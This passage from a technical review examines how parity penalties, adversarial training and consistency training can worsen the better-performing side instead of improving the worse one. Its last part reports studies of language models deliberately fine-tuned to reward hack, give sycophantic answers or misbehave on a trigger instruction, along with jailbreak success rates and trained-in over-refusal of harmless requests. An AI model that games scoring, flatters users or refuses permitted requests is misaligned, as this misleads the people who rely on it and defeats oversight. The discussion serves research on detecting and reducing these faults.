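Veldanda and colleagues found that MinDiff worked better in large networks when something else kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly. They tried stopping training early and flooding, which reverses the direction of training whenever the ordinary loss falls below a set level. They then adjusted each group's threshold to keep the gap within 10 points. After this adjustment, the largest network had an error of 5.76 per cent without MinDiff and 6.07 per cent with it. Combining MinDiff with early stopping lowered the error to 4.70 per cent, and combining it with flooding lowered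 it to 4.67 per cent. A training-set penalty can therefore be useful in a large network, but blond men make up only about 1 per cent of the photographs, so it is hard to tell from these overall figures whether blond men gained.

A more direct solution is to measure the gap on held-out data. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) proposed this because constraints that hold on a training set tend to fail slightly on new data. But *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) reports that large networks still produced unfair results on test data when their designers optimised fairness on a held-out set. Constraints that did work could increase unfairness between other groups. On chest X-rays, better parity between the sexes came with greater disparity between age groups.

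In *OxEnsemble*, Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025) had more success with held-out data on medical images. They trained 21 small classifiers on top of one fixed network, held out a different part of the data for each, and used that part to enforce the constraint. The classifiers then voted. The researchers scored each method by the best accuracy it could reach at a range of minimum recalls, with as few as 60 diseased examples in the smallest group. On one set of skin images, a single ordinary network scored 51.3 per cent, an unconstrained ensemble 57.0 and the constrained ensemble 67.7, so voting accounts for about a third of the gain. These tests used minimum rates instead of parity, so they don't show that parity becomes harmless on held-out data. In a separate test on glaucoma, the method reduced the recall gap from 6 points to under 5 and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

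### Chest X-rays

Levelling down matters more in medical diagnosis than in tasks such as recognising hats. *CheXclusion* (2020) showed that networks trained on public collections of chest X-rays had different recall for patients of different races, ages and insurance types. The gaps were smallest for networks trained on three collections combined.

In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues then tested whether fairness methods could help. They trained networks to detect fractures, collapsed lungs and the absence of any disease. Some methods aimed at *equalised odds*, which requires recall and false positive rates to be equal across groups.

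For three of these methods, the researchers gradually increased the weight on parity and tracked results for each ethnic group separately. At high weights the gaps closed, but the networks became much worse at ranking sick patients above healthy ones, and their probability estimates became less accurate. No group improved at any weight, except that recall sometimes rose, but so did false positives. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) found less damage but little benefit. Changing the weight on an equalised-odds penalty altered fairness on chest X-rays only slightly.

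Zhang and colleagues also found that many of the labels were wrong. A program had extracted them from radiologists' written reports. When a radiologist checked 1,200 reports that the program had labelled as showing no disease, 64.1 per cent of the labels were correct. These labels were least reliable for patients over 80, for whom the networks also performed worst.

This complicates the bias-variance argument, which depends on the recorded labels being correct. A network that fits these labels perfectly has learned the program's mistakes, and equal error rates measured against the labels do not necessarily mean equally good diagnosis. Better labels might narrow the gap without harming anyone, whereas a parity penalty would adjust the network to fit faulty measurements.

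### Augmentation and a stronger baseline

A fairness method can look better than it is if researchers compare it with a poorly tuned network. For *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), Tan, Hu and Zhang therefore used more than 10,000 hours of processor time to tune ordinary networks and 13 alternatives on seven image datasets. They recorded whether each group did better or worse under each alternative than under the best ordinary network.

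Their published counts cover 90 combinations of method and dataset. In 39 of them both groups lost accuracy (or ranking performance, for the medical datasets), and in 29 both gained. Only 9 showed the trade-off people usually expect from fairness methods, where the better group loses and the worse one gains. In the other 13 the better group gained and the worse one lost. Many of the differences were too small for statistical tests to separate the methods.

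The figures for recognising wavy hair in CelebA show why the accuracy gap between groups is a poor guide. Adding the reported gap to the worse group's accuracy gives the better group's accuracy.

| Training method | Worse group | Better group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.76% | 90.52% | 6.76 |
| Gap penalty (GapReg) | 83.17% | 89.07% | 5.90 |
| Worst-group training (GroupDRO) | 83.50% | 89.81% | 6.31 |
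| Random image changes (RandAugment) | 83.89% | 90.69% | 6.80 |

The gap penalty gave the smallest gap and the lowest accuracy for both groups. It did not improve both groups on any of the seven datasets, and it harmed both on five. RandAugment, which randomly rotates, recolours and otherwise alters training pictures, improved both groups on all seven by Tan and colleagues' count, but the gap widened on five. This fits the bias-variance account, since more varied training data can reduce errors in every group by different amounts.

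Synthetic data can also narrow gaps mostly by improving results for the weaker group. *FairGen* (2026) describes an image generator for medical training data that did this. In one comparison, a score for ranking sick patients above healthy ones rose from 0.71 to 0.74 for men, without falling for the stronger group.

### Many groups at once

Harm is harder to notice when there are many groups. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) studies *intersectional* groups, which combine several characteristics, such as sex, age and skin tone. Four yes-or-no characteristics produce 16 groups. Few people belong to the best-served or worst-served group, so harm to either hardly affects overall accuracy. *FYC* (2026), a study of deepfake detection across six groups, tests for levelling down by checking whether overall accuracy has fallen, which can miss a loss to one group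 if another gains.

A common measure for intersectional groups, *differential fairness*, is the logarithm of the best group's performance divided by the worst group's. It ranks recalls of 0.50 and 0.60 as fairer than 0.65 and 0.95, even though both groups do better in the second case. Maheshwari and colleagues proposed *α-intersectional fairness*, which also counts how badly the worst group does:

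score = α × worst group's error + (1 − α) × (1 − best group's error ÷ worst group's error)

A lower score is fairer. At α = 0 only the comparison between groups matters, and at α = 1 only the worst group's error does. In the example, the second classifier becomes the fairer one when α exceeds 0.81. (The formula printed in the paper omits the "1 −" inside the last bracket, but only the version above gives the paper's own figure of 0.81.)

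In a test on recognising smiles in CelebA, FairGrad raised the false positive rate from 0.08 to 0.14 in the best group and from 0.36 to 0.39 in the worst, yet differential fairness improved slightly, from 0.36 to 0.34. Adversarial training reduced the false positive rate in both groups, to 0.07 and 0.32, so fairness training doesn't always level down. In the worst group, the best method's advantage over ordinary training shrank from 0.26 when groups were defined by one characteristic to 0.03 when they were defined by four, because each group then had fewer training examples.

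The new measure is less effective at detecting levelling down than it appears. By the formula above, FairGrad still counts as an improvement unless α is greater than 0.82, and the paper recommends values of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. The published scores rank FairGrad as less fair at 0.50, but they match the formula without the "1 −", which scores more equal groups as less fair. With the "1 −" included, the score improves at every α below 1 if only the best group gets worse. The separate error rates are better evidence of levelling down than either combined measure.

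### Objectives that consider only the worst group

A worst-group objective doesn't reward making the better group worse, but it doesn't prevent it either. For example, if two groups' error rates change from 0.10 and 0.30 to 0.28 and 0.29, the objective improves because the largest error has fallen by 0.01.

Aiming at the worst group does not guarantee that it improves, either. GroupDRO, a widely used method, gives more weight during training to the groups that currently have the highest loss. In the comparison by Tan and colleagues, it left both groups worse off on five of seven datasets. Zhang and colleagues found that neither GroupDRO nor two similar methods outperformed simple balancing, which shows the network equal numbers of examples from each group. One reason may be that GroupDRO also relies on training loss, which carries little information once a network has fitted its data. Veldanda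 and colleagues note that GroupDRO's developers found it failed when training loss approached zero, so they combined it with early stopping and other limits on fitting.

Adaptive g-SMOTE avoids this problem by choosing the worst group on held-out data. Zietlow and colleagues tested it with four groups: men and women with a given feature, and men and women without it. With 160,000 training images, average worst-group accuracy across 32 features rose from 61.74 to 68.06 per cent. Adding synthetic images without targeting a group raised it to only 61.84 per cent, so targeting produced nearly all the gain.

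Overall accuracy fell from 87.37 to 85.77 per cent, so accuracy must have fallen for at least one of the other groups. This looks like a transfer, in which the network recognises more people with a rare feature but makes more mistakes about others. Unlike the recall penalty, it substantially improved results for the group that was doing worst.

A network that always outputs "yes" has perfect worst-group recall, so Zietlow and colleagues recommend worst-group accuracy instead. The worst group can also change. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), which examines simpler classifiers, compared the worst group before and after threshold adjustment in cases its audit had flagged. The worst group differed 73 per cent of the time, although it also differed 58 per cent of the time when only the random starting point of training was changed. A rise in worst-group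 accuracy therefore doesn't show that the people who were originally worst off have gained.

Tan and colleagues use a stricter standard, *fairness without harm*, which requires that no group have a higher error than it would with ordinary training. The four-group network fails this standard because at least one group lost accuracy. A designer could still prefer that network if missing a rare feature is much more harmful than a false alarm, as it may be in cancer screening.

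## Image classifiers trained to give the same answer under adversarial noise

Adversarial noise is a change to a picture, usually too slight for people to notice, that an attacker designs to make a classifier give the wrong answer. One defence trains the classifier to give the same output with or without the noise. The two components are the classifier's outputs on the clean picture, usually the better one, and on the noisy picture. Adversarial training keeps reopening the gap between them by searching for new damaging noise at every step, unlike the fairness penalties that stop working once a network has fitted its training photographs.

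### How TRADES can damage the clean output

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced TRADES, a widely used method of this kind. For a picture x with correct label y, its loss is

loss = L(f(x), y) + β × max L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the network's output, a probability for each class, and L measures the difference between its two inputs. The first term compares the output on the original picture, x, with the correct label. The second, the agreement term, compares that output with the output on x′, a noisy copy of the picture, and has weight β. "Max" means that training uses the noise that causes the most disagreement. It finds this noise approximately, by altering the picture in a series of small steps. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a faster form of adversarial training, describes the usual set-up, in which β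 is 6 and the agreement term is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

The agreement term does not include the correct label, and the published algorithm sends gradients through both outputs, so training can move either output towards the other. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 on the clean picture and 0.40 on the noisy one. Training can bring the two outputs closer by raising the 0.40 or by lowering the 0.95.

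| Outcome | Clean output | Noisy output | Loss at β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.95 | 0.40 | 4.24 |
| Levelling up | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Levelling down | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.81 |

Levelling up gives by far the lowest loss, but the network may not be able to do it. If the noisy output is stuck at 0.40, the loss is lowest when the clean output is about 0.48, and the network then misclassifies both pictures. At β = 1, the best clean output would be about 0.73, which is less confident than before but still correct.

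Zhang and colleagues' analysis points to the same risk. They split the error rate under noise into natural error, from pictures that the network gets wrong even when they are clean, and boundary error, from pictures that it gets wrong only with noise. Training for agreement reduces boundary error, but it can do this by making the network misclassify the clean version of a picture that it already got wrong with noise. That picture then counts as natural error instead. The gap between clean and noisy accuracy narrows, but the network is no more robust.

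Their experiments with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, show what happens as β increases.

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Increasing β from 0.1 to 1 raised robustness by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4. Increasing it from 3 to 5 raised robustness by only 1 point and lowered clean accuracy by 2. On handwritten digits, an easier task, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the whole range of β. Because robustness rose as clean accuracy fell, we can't tell from these figures whether all of the loss in clean accuracy was necessary.

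### Accuracy in 2019 and now

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The table lists the best of them alongside the 2019 results. The noise can change each colour value by up to about 8 steps out of 255 for CIFAR-10, and by up to 4 for ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes. Ordinary networks misclassify almost every image under noise this strong.

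| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary network, 2019 | 95.29% | near zero |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, 2019 | 84.92% | 56.61% |
| CIFAR-10, best ordinary model now | 99.50% | near zero |
| CIFAR-10, most robust model now | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet, best ordinary model now | 91.0% | near zero |
| ImageNet, most robust model now | 78.80% | 62.12% |

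Progress on CIFAR-10 has been greater than the table suggests, because the current figures come from AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks than the one used in 2019. In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) retrained the TRADES network, which scored 51.75 per cent against AutoAttack.

The most robust models often differ in design from the most accurate ones, so Bunzel also compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. On clean pictures, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Smaller networks still lose a lot of robustness if they keep high clean accuracy. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), a network trained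 on many noise strengths at once had an accuracy of 94.19 per cent on clean CIFAR-10 pictures but 48.27 per cent at the strongest noise.

### A cost that may lie in the data

Another explanation is that the data cause some of the drop in accuracy, whatever the loss function. Suppose one feature of a picture matches its label 90 per cent of the time and noise cannot alter it. Hundreds of other features each match the label only slightly more often than chance, but averaging them gives the right answer 99 per cent of the time. If slight noise can reverse all the weak features at once, a robust classifier has to ignore them, which limits its accuracy to 90 per cent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out a theorem of this kind. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) credits the idea of an inherent conflict between accuracy and robustness to Tsipras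 and colleagues, and notes that Ilyas and colleagues attribute the conflict to features that predict the label well but are sensitive to small changes.

Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme example. They divide a line into strips whose width equals the strength of the noise, with labels that alternate from strip to strip. A classifier that has learned the strips makes no mistakes on clean points, but noise can make it misclassify every point. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time with or without noise, so it is more robust. As β grows, TRADES moves from the first classifier towards the second, a collapse that in this case halves the error under noise.

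If robustness inherently requires losing accuracy on clean pictures, training transfers accuracy from clean pictures to noisy ones. But the theorem applies only to some kinds of data, which may not include photographs. People recognise the noisy pictures as easily as the clean ones, so the features that survive the noise must be enough to classify pictures as accurately as people do. It is unclear whether a network can learn those features from 50,000 training pictures.

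The agreement term cannot be the whole cause of the drop in accuracy either. Standard adversarial training has no such term and trains the network to label noisy pictures correctly. In tests by Waseda and colleagues on ResNet-18, a fairly small network, it reached 83.77 per cent accuracy on clean pictures, compared with 81.25 for TRADES. Bunzel gives 93.02 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-18, so most of the drop occurs without an agreement term.

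Some of that loss is avoidable too. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified training pictures that the network classified correctly but could misclassify under noise a tenth of the usual strength. Weakening the noise on these pictures raised clean accuracy and hardly affected robustness, while weakening it on the other pictures made the network much less robust. They conclude that a network should keep its answer the same under noise but let its internal representation of the picture change.

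Another test is to add training data, since an inherent loss of clean accuracy would remain even with unlimited pictures. But *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* reports that methods that add unlabelled pictures have improved the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The most direct test of the agreement term is to keep the data, network and noise the same but stop the term from moving the clean output. If clean accuracy then rises without a loss of robustness, the two-sided term was levelling down.

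### Holding the clean output fixed

Waseda and colleagues ran this test. They worked mainly with a network's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes before choosing a class. If z is the representation of the clean picture and z′ that of the noisy one, they split the agreement term into two halves:

distance(z′, z) = ½ distance(z′, fixed z) + ½ distance(fixed z′, z)

"Fixed" marks a stop-gradient. The two halves have the same value but different gradients. The first moves the noisy representation towards the clean one, which Waseda and colleagues call purification. The second moves the clean representation towards the noisy one, which they call corruption.

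They then measured whether the agreement term and the classification loss pushed the network's parameters in opposite directions. With the two-sided term, this happened for more than 40 per cent of the parameters. Training with only the corruption half of the term caused strong conflict, while training with only the purification half eased it.

However, the stop-gradient did not reliably help by itself. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it lowered clean accuracy from 82.93 to 82.47 per cent and robust accuracy from 46.50 to 45.21 per cent. Waseda and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using averages over the pictures it is processing. Clean and noisy pictures produce different averages, so a single set suits neither. The stop-gradient makes this mismatch worse because it removes half of the agreement term, which lets the clean and noisy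 representations drift further apart.

To solve this, they normalised clean and noisy pictures separately during training. At test time the network uses only the normalisation for noisy pictures, so it does not need to detect whether someone has tampered with a picture. With this change, the stop-gradient raised accuracy on clean pictures in all four comparisons.

| Network and dataset | Two-sided term: clean / robust | One-sided term: clean / robust |
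|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 84.35% / 47.96% | 85.51% / 49.30% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 87.13% / 47.31% | 88.27% / 47.98% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 62.41% / 22.45% | 67.04% / 22.25% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 62.72% / 24.32% | 67.87% / 24.46% |

The gains of about 5 points on CIFAR-100, with almost no change in robustness, are good evidence that the two-sided term had been levelling down. The researchers also added a small network, called a predictor, that estimates the clean representation from the noisy one. This made training steadier and raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by another 0.8 or 1.7 points, depending on the table in the paper.

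A one-sided version of TRADES, which uses a stop-gradient, raised clean accuracy on ResNet-18 from 81.25 to 85.62 per cent and left robustness unchanged at about 48.5 per cent. This version also trains the network to label noisy pictures correctly, so the gain is not due to the stop-gradient alone. Removing only the stop-gradient lowered clean accuracy to 82.13 per cent and raised robustness slightly, to 48.97 per cent. The stop-gradient therefore contributed about 3.5 points of clean accuracy, compared with the gap of nearly 12 points between TRADES and an ordinary ResNet-18.

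The complete method, which applies the one-sided term to several layers, reached 87.82 per cent accuracy on clean pictures, still about 5 points below the ordinary network, and 49.02 per cent under adversarial noise. When a network trained this way used its normalisation for clean pictures, its clean accuracy rose to 92.84 per cent, but its accuracy under adversarial noise fell to 1.98 per cent. The last few points of clean accuracy seem to depend on features that noise can destroy, as the inherent account predicts.

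Another way to keep the target fixed is to take it from a separate model. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) did this for extra unlabelled pictures, training the new network so that its outputs under noise matched those of an ordinary network that no longer changed.

Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, used a frozen model in two systems that locate a camera by finding the most similar picture in a database. Adversarial noise of one step out of 255 reduced the share of correct top matches to 0.2 per cent or less. Their method keeps the representation of each noisy picture close to the original model's representation of the clean picture. The table gives averages over four test sets for one of the systems.

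| Training | Clean | Noise of 2 steps | Noise of 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training without the anchor | 61.7% | 46.4% | 32.0% |
| Adversarial training with the anchor | 71.9% | 46.1% | 22.8% |

Against weaker noise, the anchor saved 10 points of clean accuracy at almost no cost. Against stronger noise, it gave up 9 points of robustness in exchange. It also protected clean accuracy less well on places unlike those in the training data, where both systems lost between 17 and 24 points. The version without an anchor had no agreement term at all, so this experiment shows what a one-sided target can add, but not what a two-sided one would have done. (Developers also use fixed targets to train language models to ignore misleading cues in prompts.)

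### Matching two views without any labels

Unlike TRADES, SimSiam has no classification term to resist collapse. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) introduced SimSiam to learn from unlabelled photographs. It makes two randomly altered views of a photograph, for instance by cropping and recolouring it, and trains a network to give them similar representations. A stop-gradient holds one representation fixed while a predictor transforms the other to match it. The two views then swap roles, and the loss averages the two results.

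Chen and He tested the representations by training a simple classifier on them to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and it was 67.7 per cent accurate. When they removed the stop-gradient and changed nothing else, the loss quickly reached its lowest possible value, the network gave the same output for every photograph, and accuracy fell to 0.1 per cent, the level of random guessing.

Removing SimSiam's predictor instead of its stop-gradient also caused collapse, because the stop-gradient then has no real effect. Each view is the fixed target in one half of the loss and receives the gradient in the other, so the two halves add up to an ordinary two-sided gradient at half strength. Waseda and colleagues, by contrast, always use the clean picture as the target. SimSiam has no better view, so its stop-gradient must prevent collapse in some way other than protecting one.

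Chen and He suggested that SimSiam alternates between choosing a target for each photograph and training the network to match it. They acknowledged that this does not explain why the outputs stay different. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) offers a partial explanation using a simplified model. Instead of a neural network, the model has movable points that stand for pictures and classes, and training pulls each picture and its class together. If each picture fits one class, the classes stay apart.

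Now suppose that a fraction r of the pictures fit no single class and pull on all of them equally. These pictures settle at the average of the class points. Each class point settles at the average of its own pictures and the shared ones, so its distance d from the overall average must satisfy

d = (1 − r) × d

When r is above zero, the only solution is d = 0, so all the classes end up in the same place. If r is small, this happens slowly, so accuracy first rises and then falls. Yao and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained real networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

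Adding a predictor and a stop-gradient allows another solution. The classes can stay apart if applying the predictor twice shrinks the differences between them by exactly 1 − r, which accounts for the pull of the shared pictures. Without the stop-gradient, extra gradient terms change the balance. The classes could then stay apart only if a combination of the predictor's effects stretched some difference by more than any predictor can, so collapse is the only resting state.

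With the stop-gradient, collapsed solutions are still among those with the lowest loss, but training no longer takes the steepest route down the loss. The theory proves that states without collapse exist, but not that training will always reach one, and Yao and colleagues note that collapse can still occasionally happen in long runs. Their model also uses class labels and a simple linear predictor, so it explains SimSiam only by analogy.

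## Language models trained to ignore misleading cues in the prompt

A language model that answers a question correctly may change its answer when the user adds "I think the answer is B". Researchers call this tendency to agree with users sycophancy. The components here are the model's responses to a *clean* prompt, which contains only the request, and a *wrapped* prompt, which adds a cue to the same request.

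*Consistency training* teaches a model to respond similarly to related inputs or samples, usually with its own outputs as targets. The two main methods for handling misleading cues use the response to the clean prompt, which lacks the cue, as a fixed target, much as one-sided methods for image classifiers fix the output on the clean picture. This guards against levelling down as long as the clean response is better than the cued one.

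### Copying the answer or the activations

*Bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced, works on the model's answers. The original model first answers the clean prompt. Its answer is a series of tokens (words or parts of words), y₁, y₂ and so on. Training then teaches the model to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt, by minimising

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

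Here p is the probability the model assigns to each token of the target, given the wrapped prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose the clean answer is the single letter C, and the model gives C a probability of 0.2 after a user suggests B. The loss is 1.61, and raising the probability to 0.9 reduces it to 0.11. The loss does not depend on which answer is correct, so training would push the model towards C even if C was wrong and the user's B was right.

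*Activation consistency training* (ACT) works on activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer on the way to an answer. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced it with the loss

loss = average of ‖h(wrapped) − fixed h₀(clean)‖²

where h stands for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of the original model. "Fixed" marks a stop-gradient, as in the image models. The average covers every layer, but only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, because training on all positions made the model behave erratically. ACT needs no answers at all, since it compares only how the model processes the two prompts.

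Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching activations could help. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on clean prompts and copied them into the model as it processed the wrapped prompts. This raised the share of questions on which it resisted a wrong suggestion from 49 to 86 per cent. Copying them at only one layer raised it to 65 per cent. ACT trains the model to produce such activations without the copying.

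The two methods affect the model differently. Training Gemma 3 4B with BCT made its answers to the two prompts more alike but moved its activations further apart.

### Gains and losses on Google's models

In the sycophancy experiments, every wrapped training prompt stated a preference for an incorrect answer. The researchers then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with and without a wrong suggestion from the user. In the table, "resists" is the share of questions on which the model did not pick the suggested wrong answer, and "accuracy" is its score on the questions without a suggestion.

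| Model | Resists: original / BCT / ACT | Accuracy: original / BCT / ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% / 61.7% / 64.0% | 61.0% / 61.6% / 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% / 80.0% / 82.4% | 76.9% / 78.7% / 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% / 74.0% / 73.3% | 65.9% / 66.0% / 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% / 79.5% / 80.1% | 81.4% / 82.3% / 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% / 89.2% / 86.7% | 90.3% / 89.1% / 87.8% |

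For the four Gemma models, resistance to wrong suggestions rose by 10 to 15 points, and accuracy mostly held steady or improved slightly. This is close to levelling up, although a model that resists a wrong suggestion may still pick a different wrong answer.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from May 2025, gained less because it was already fairly resistant to misleading cues. With ACT, its accuracy on clean questions fell by 2.5 points, while its resistance rose by only 0.7 points, an increase that could be due to chance. A fixed target does not rule out such losses, because the same network answers the questions both with and without the cues.

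The choice of target mattered much more. The researchers kept the wrapped prompts but used answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker OpenAI model, as targets. Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.3 to 66.4 per cent and its resistance from 86.0 to 81.4. The targets were worse than what Gemini could already produce, and because they were fixed, only Gemini could change.

Irpan and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts that surround a harmful request with text meant to stop the model from refusing it. On one set of jailbreaks, BCT cut the success rate against Gemini from 67.8 to 2.9 per cent, and ACT cut it to 52.2 per cent. BCT also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. The share it answered fell from 89.5 to 77.9 per cent on one test and from 98.1 to 73.1 per cent on another. ACT lowered these shares to 81.4 and 95.2 per cent.

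The training data may explain some of this over-refusal. The researchers kept only examples in which the model refused the clean request and complied with the wrapped one, so every target was a refusal. A model can fit such data by ignoring the wrapping or by refusing more often in general, and refusing everything would be a form of collapse. The researchers expect that adding examples of harmless requests, a standard practice, would reduce the problem. With milder training settings, the model also lost less helpfulness but gained less safety.

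### When the clean answer is the worse one

That selection of examples also ensured that the side held fixed was the better one. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods assume the model behaves well on clean prompts, and could make it consistently unsafe if it doesn't.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when the model already behaves badly. The two researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to produce 108 deliberately misaligned ones. Each had one of four faults:

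- Reward hacking is gaming the way a task is scored instead of doing the task.
- Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour on many subjects after training on a narrow one, in this case risky financial advice.
- Reliance on a spurious correlation means using a misleading shortcut, such as treating any restaurant review that mentions ambiance as positive.
- Sycophancy here means confirming a user's wrong answer to a problem in arithmetic.

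They applied seven consistency methods in 602 runs and measured how often each fault appeared before and after. The table gives the average change in percentage points for ACT and BCT, with 20 runs behind each figure. (The paper's total includes only 80 runs of these two methods, although its results imply 160.)

| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
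| Spurious correlation | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The falls in reward hacking and emergent misalignment each appeared in at least 19 of 20 runs. ACT reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs, and BCT reduced it in 7 of 20. The BCT result is not clearly different from chance, nor are the two results for spurious correlations.

Africa and Mani attribute the difference from the earlier results to the models each study started with. Irpan's team used ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts were usually not sycophantic. The models in the new study were already systematically sycophantic, so even their answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic, and training taught them to answer the wrapped prompts the same way.

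This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In the paper's example, the clean prompt asks only for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, so it contains no opinion to agree with. The wrapped prompt adds the user's wrong answer. A model might still respond to the clean prompt with stock praise, since Africa and Mani found that sycophantic outputs followed a rigid template of validation and praise. But their main results do not include a measure of how sycophantic the clean answers were, which would be the most direct test.

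A second possible cause is the source of the training target. Irpan's team took it from the original model. The newer paper's appendix describes recomputing the target on the clean prompt at each training step, so it can drift as the model changes, even with a stop-gradient.

A third possibility is that the training damaged the models generally. In one table, their MMLU accuracy is 28 per cent after ACT and 26 per cent after BCT, compared with about 52 per cent after the other methods and 25 per cent for guessing. The paper's capability tables conflict with each other, so these figures are unreliable. If they are right, reward hacking could have fallen partly because the models could barely do the tasks, and so couldn't game them either. The sycophancy figures would also be harder to interpret, since the judge had to class every response, even nonsense, as either agreeing with the user or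 correcting the mistake.

A better test of the explanation would start with misaligned models whose clean answers are good. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran something close to this test in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They fine-tuned models on harmful data under a special instruction, so that the models misbehaved when the instruction was present and behaved well without it. They then used BCT to train the models to give their good answers even when the prompt contained the instruction. Misaligned responses to those prompts dropped to nearly zero, and responses to clean prompts remained good. Deliberate misalignment therefore does not in itself prevent BCT from working, provided that the model's answers to clean prompts are free of it.

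### Training on a model's own answers

In the other five methods studied by Africa and Mani, the model answers each prompt, a procedure selects or revises the answers, and the model trains on the results. These methods don't use clean and wrapped versions of a prompt. (A different approach uses agreement among the samples as a reward.) The table gives the average change in percentage points for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. It also includes a control, greedy self-training, which trains the model on one answer per prompt without selecting or revising it.

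| Method | How it obtains the training answer | Reward hacking | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | Takes the answer to which the model gives the highest average probability | −2.8 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | Generates answers in different ways and lets another model choose | −27.7 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | Keeps an answer if it agrees with one in another format | −2.0 | +4.2 |
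| Self-refinement | Asks the model to improve its draft | −11.6 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | Adds the model's own score to its answer | −1.5 | +6.0 |
| Greedy self-training | Takes the most probable token at each step | −7.1 | −0.7 |

Africa and Mani first tried to explain such changes with a proposition about selection. Suppose a method generates k answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Let η(s) be the share of answers with score s that are misaligned. The chance of keeping a misaligned answer is the average value of η at the highest of the k scores. If η rises with the score, selection makes misalignment more common, and a larger k strengthens the effect. If η falls as the score rises, selection makes misalignment rarer.

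For example, suppose half of all answers get a high score and half a low one, and that 60 per cent of the high-scoring answers and 40 per cent of the low-scoring ones are misaligned. A single random answer is misaligned half the time. With three answers, there is a 7 in 8 chance that at least one has a high score, so keeping the highest-scoring answer raises the chance of misalignment to 57.5 per cent. If both groups were 50 per cent misaligned, selecting by score would not change that chance.

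The second case was much more common. For most combinations of method and fault, η varied by less than 10 points between the highest and lowest scores. Increasing k did not have the predicted steady effect either. In a test on reward hacking, self-rewarding worked best with a single candidate and had no effect with eight.

The researchers concluded that the main cause was an overall shift in the training data, since the answers a model generates for training differ from its usual outputs in style and content, even if nobody selects among them. The control supports this for reward hacking, because it reduced reward hacking more than three of the five methods did.

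Sycophancy fits less well. Four of the five methods raised it while the control left it almost unchanged, so selecting or revising answers seems to matter here. But the curves for sycophancy were nearly flat too, so the proposition cannot explain the rise under self-confidence. Nor does it apply to self-refinement, which raised sycophancy most, because that method revises an answer instead of choosing the highest-scoring one. The evidence that the methods differ from the control is also weak, because only multi-view consistency was significantly worse in direct comparisons, and most of the methods sampled answers at random while the control did not.

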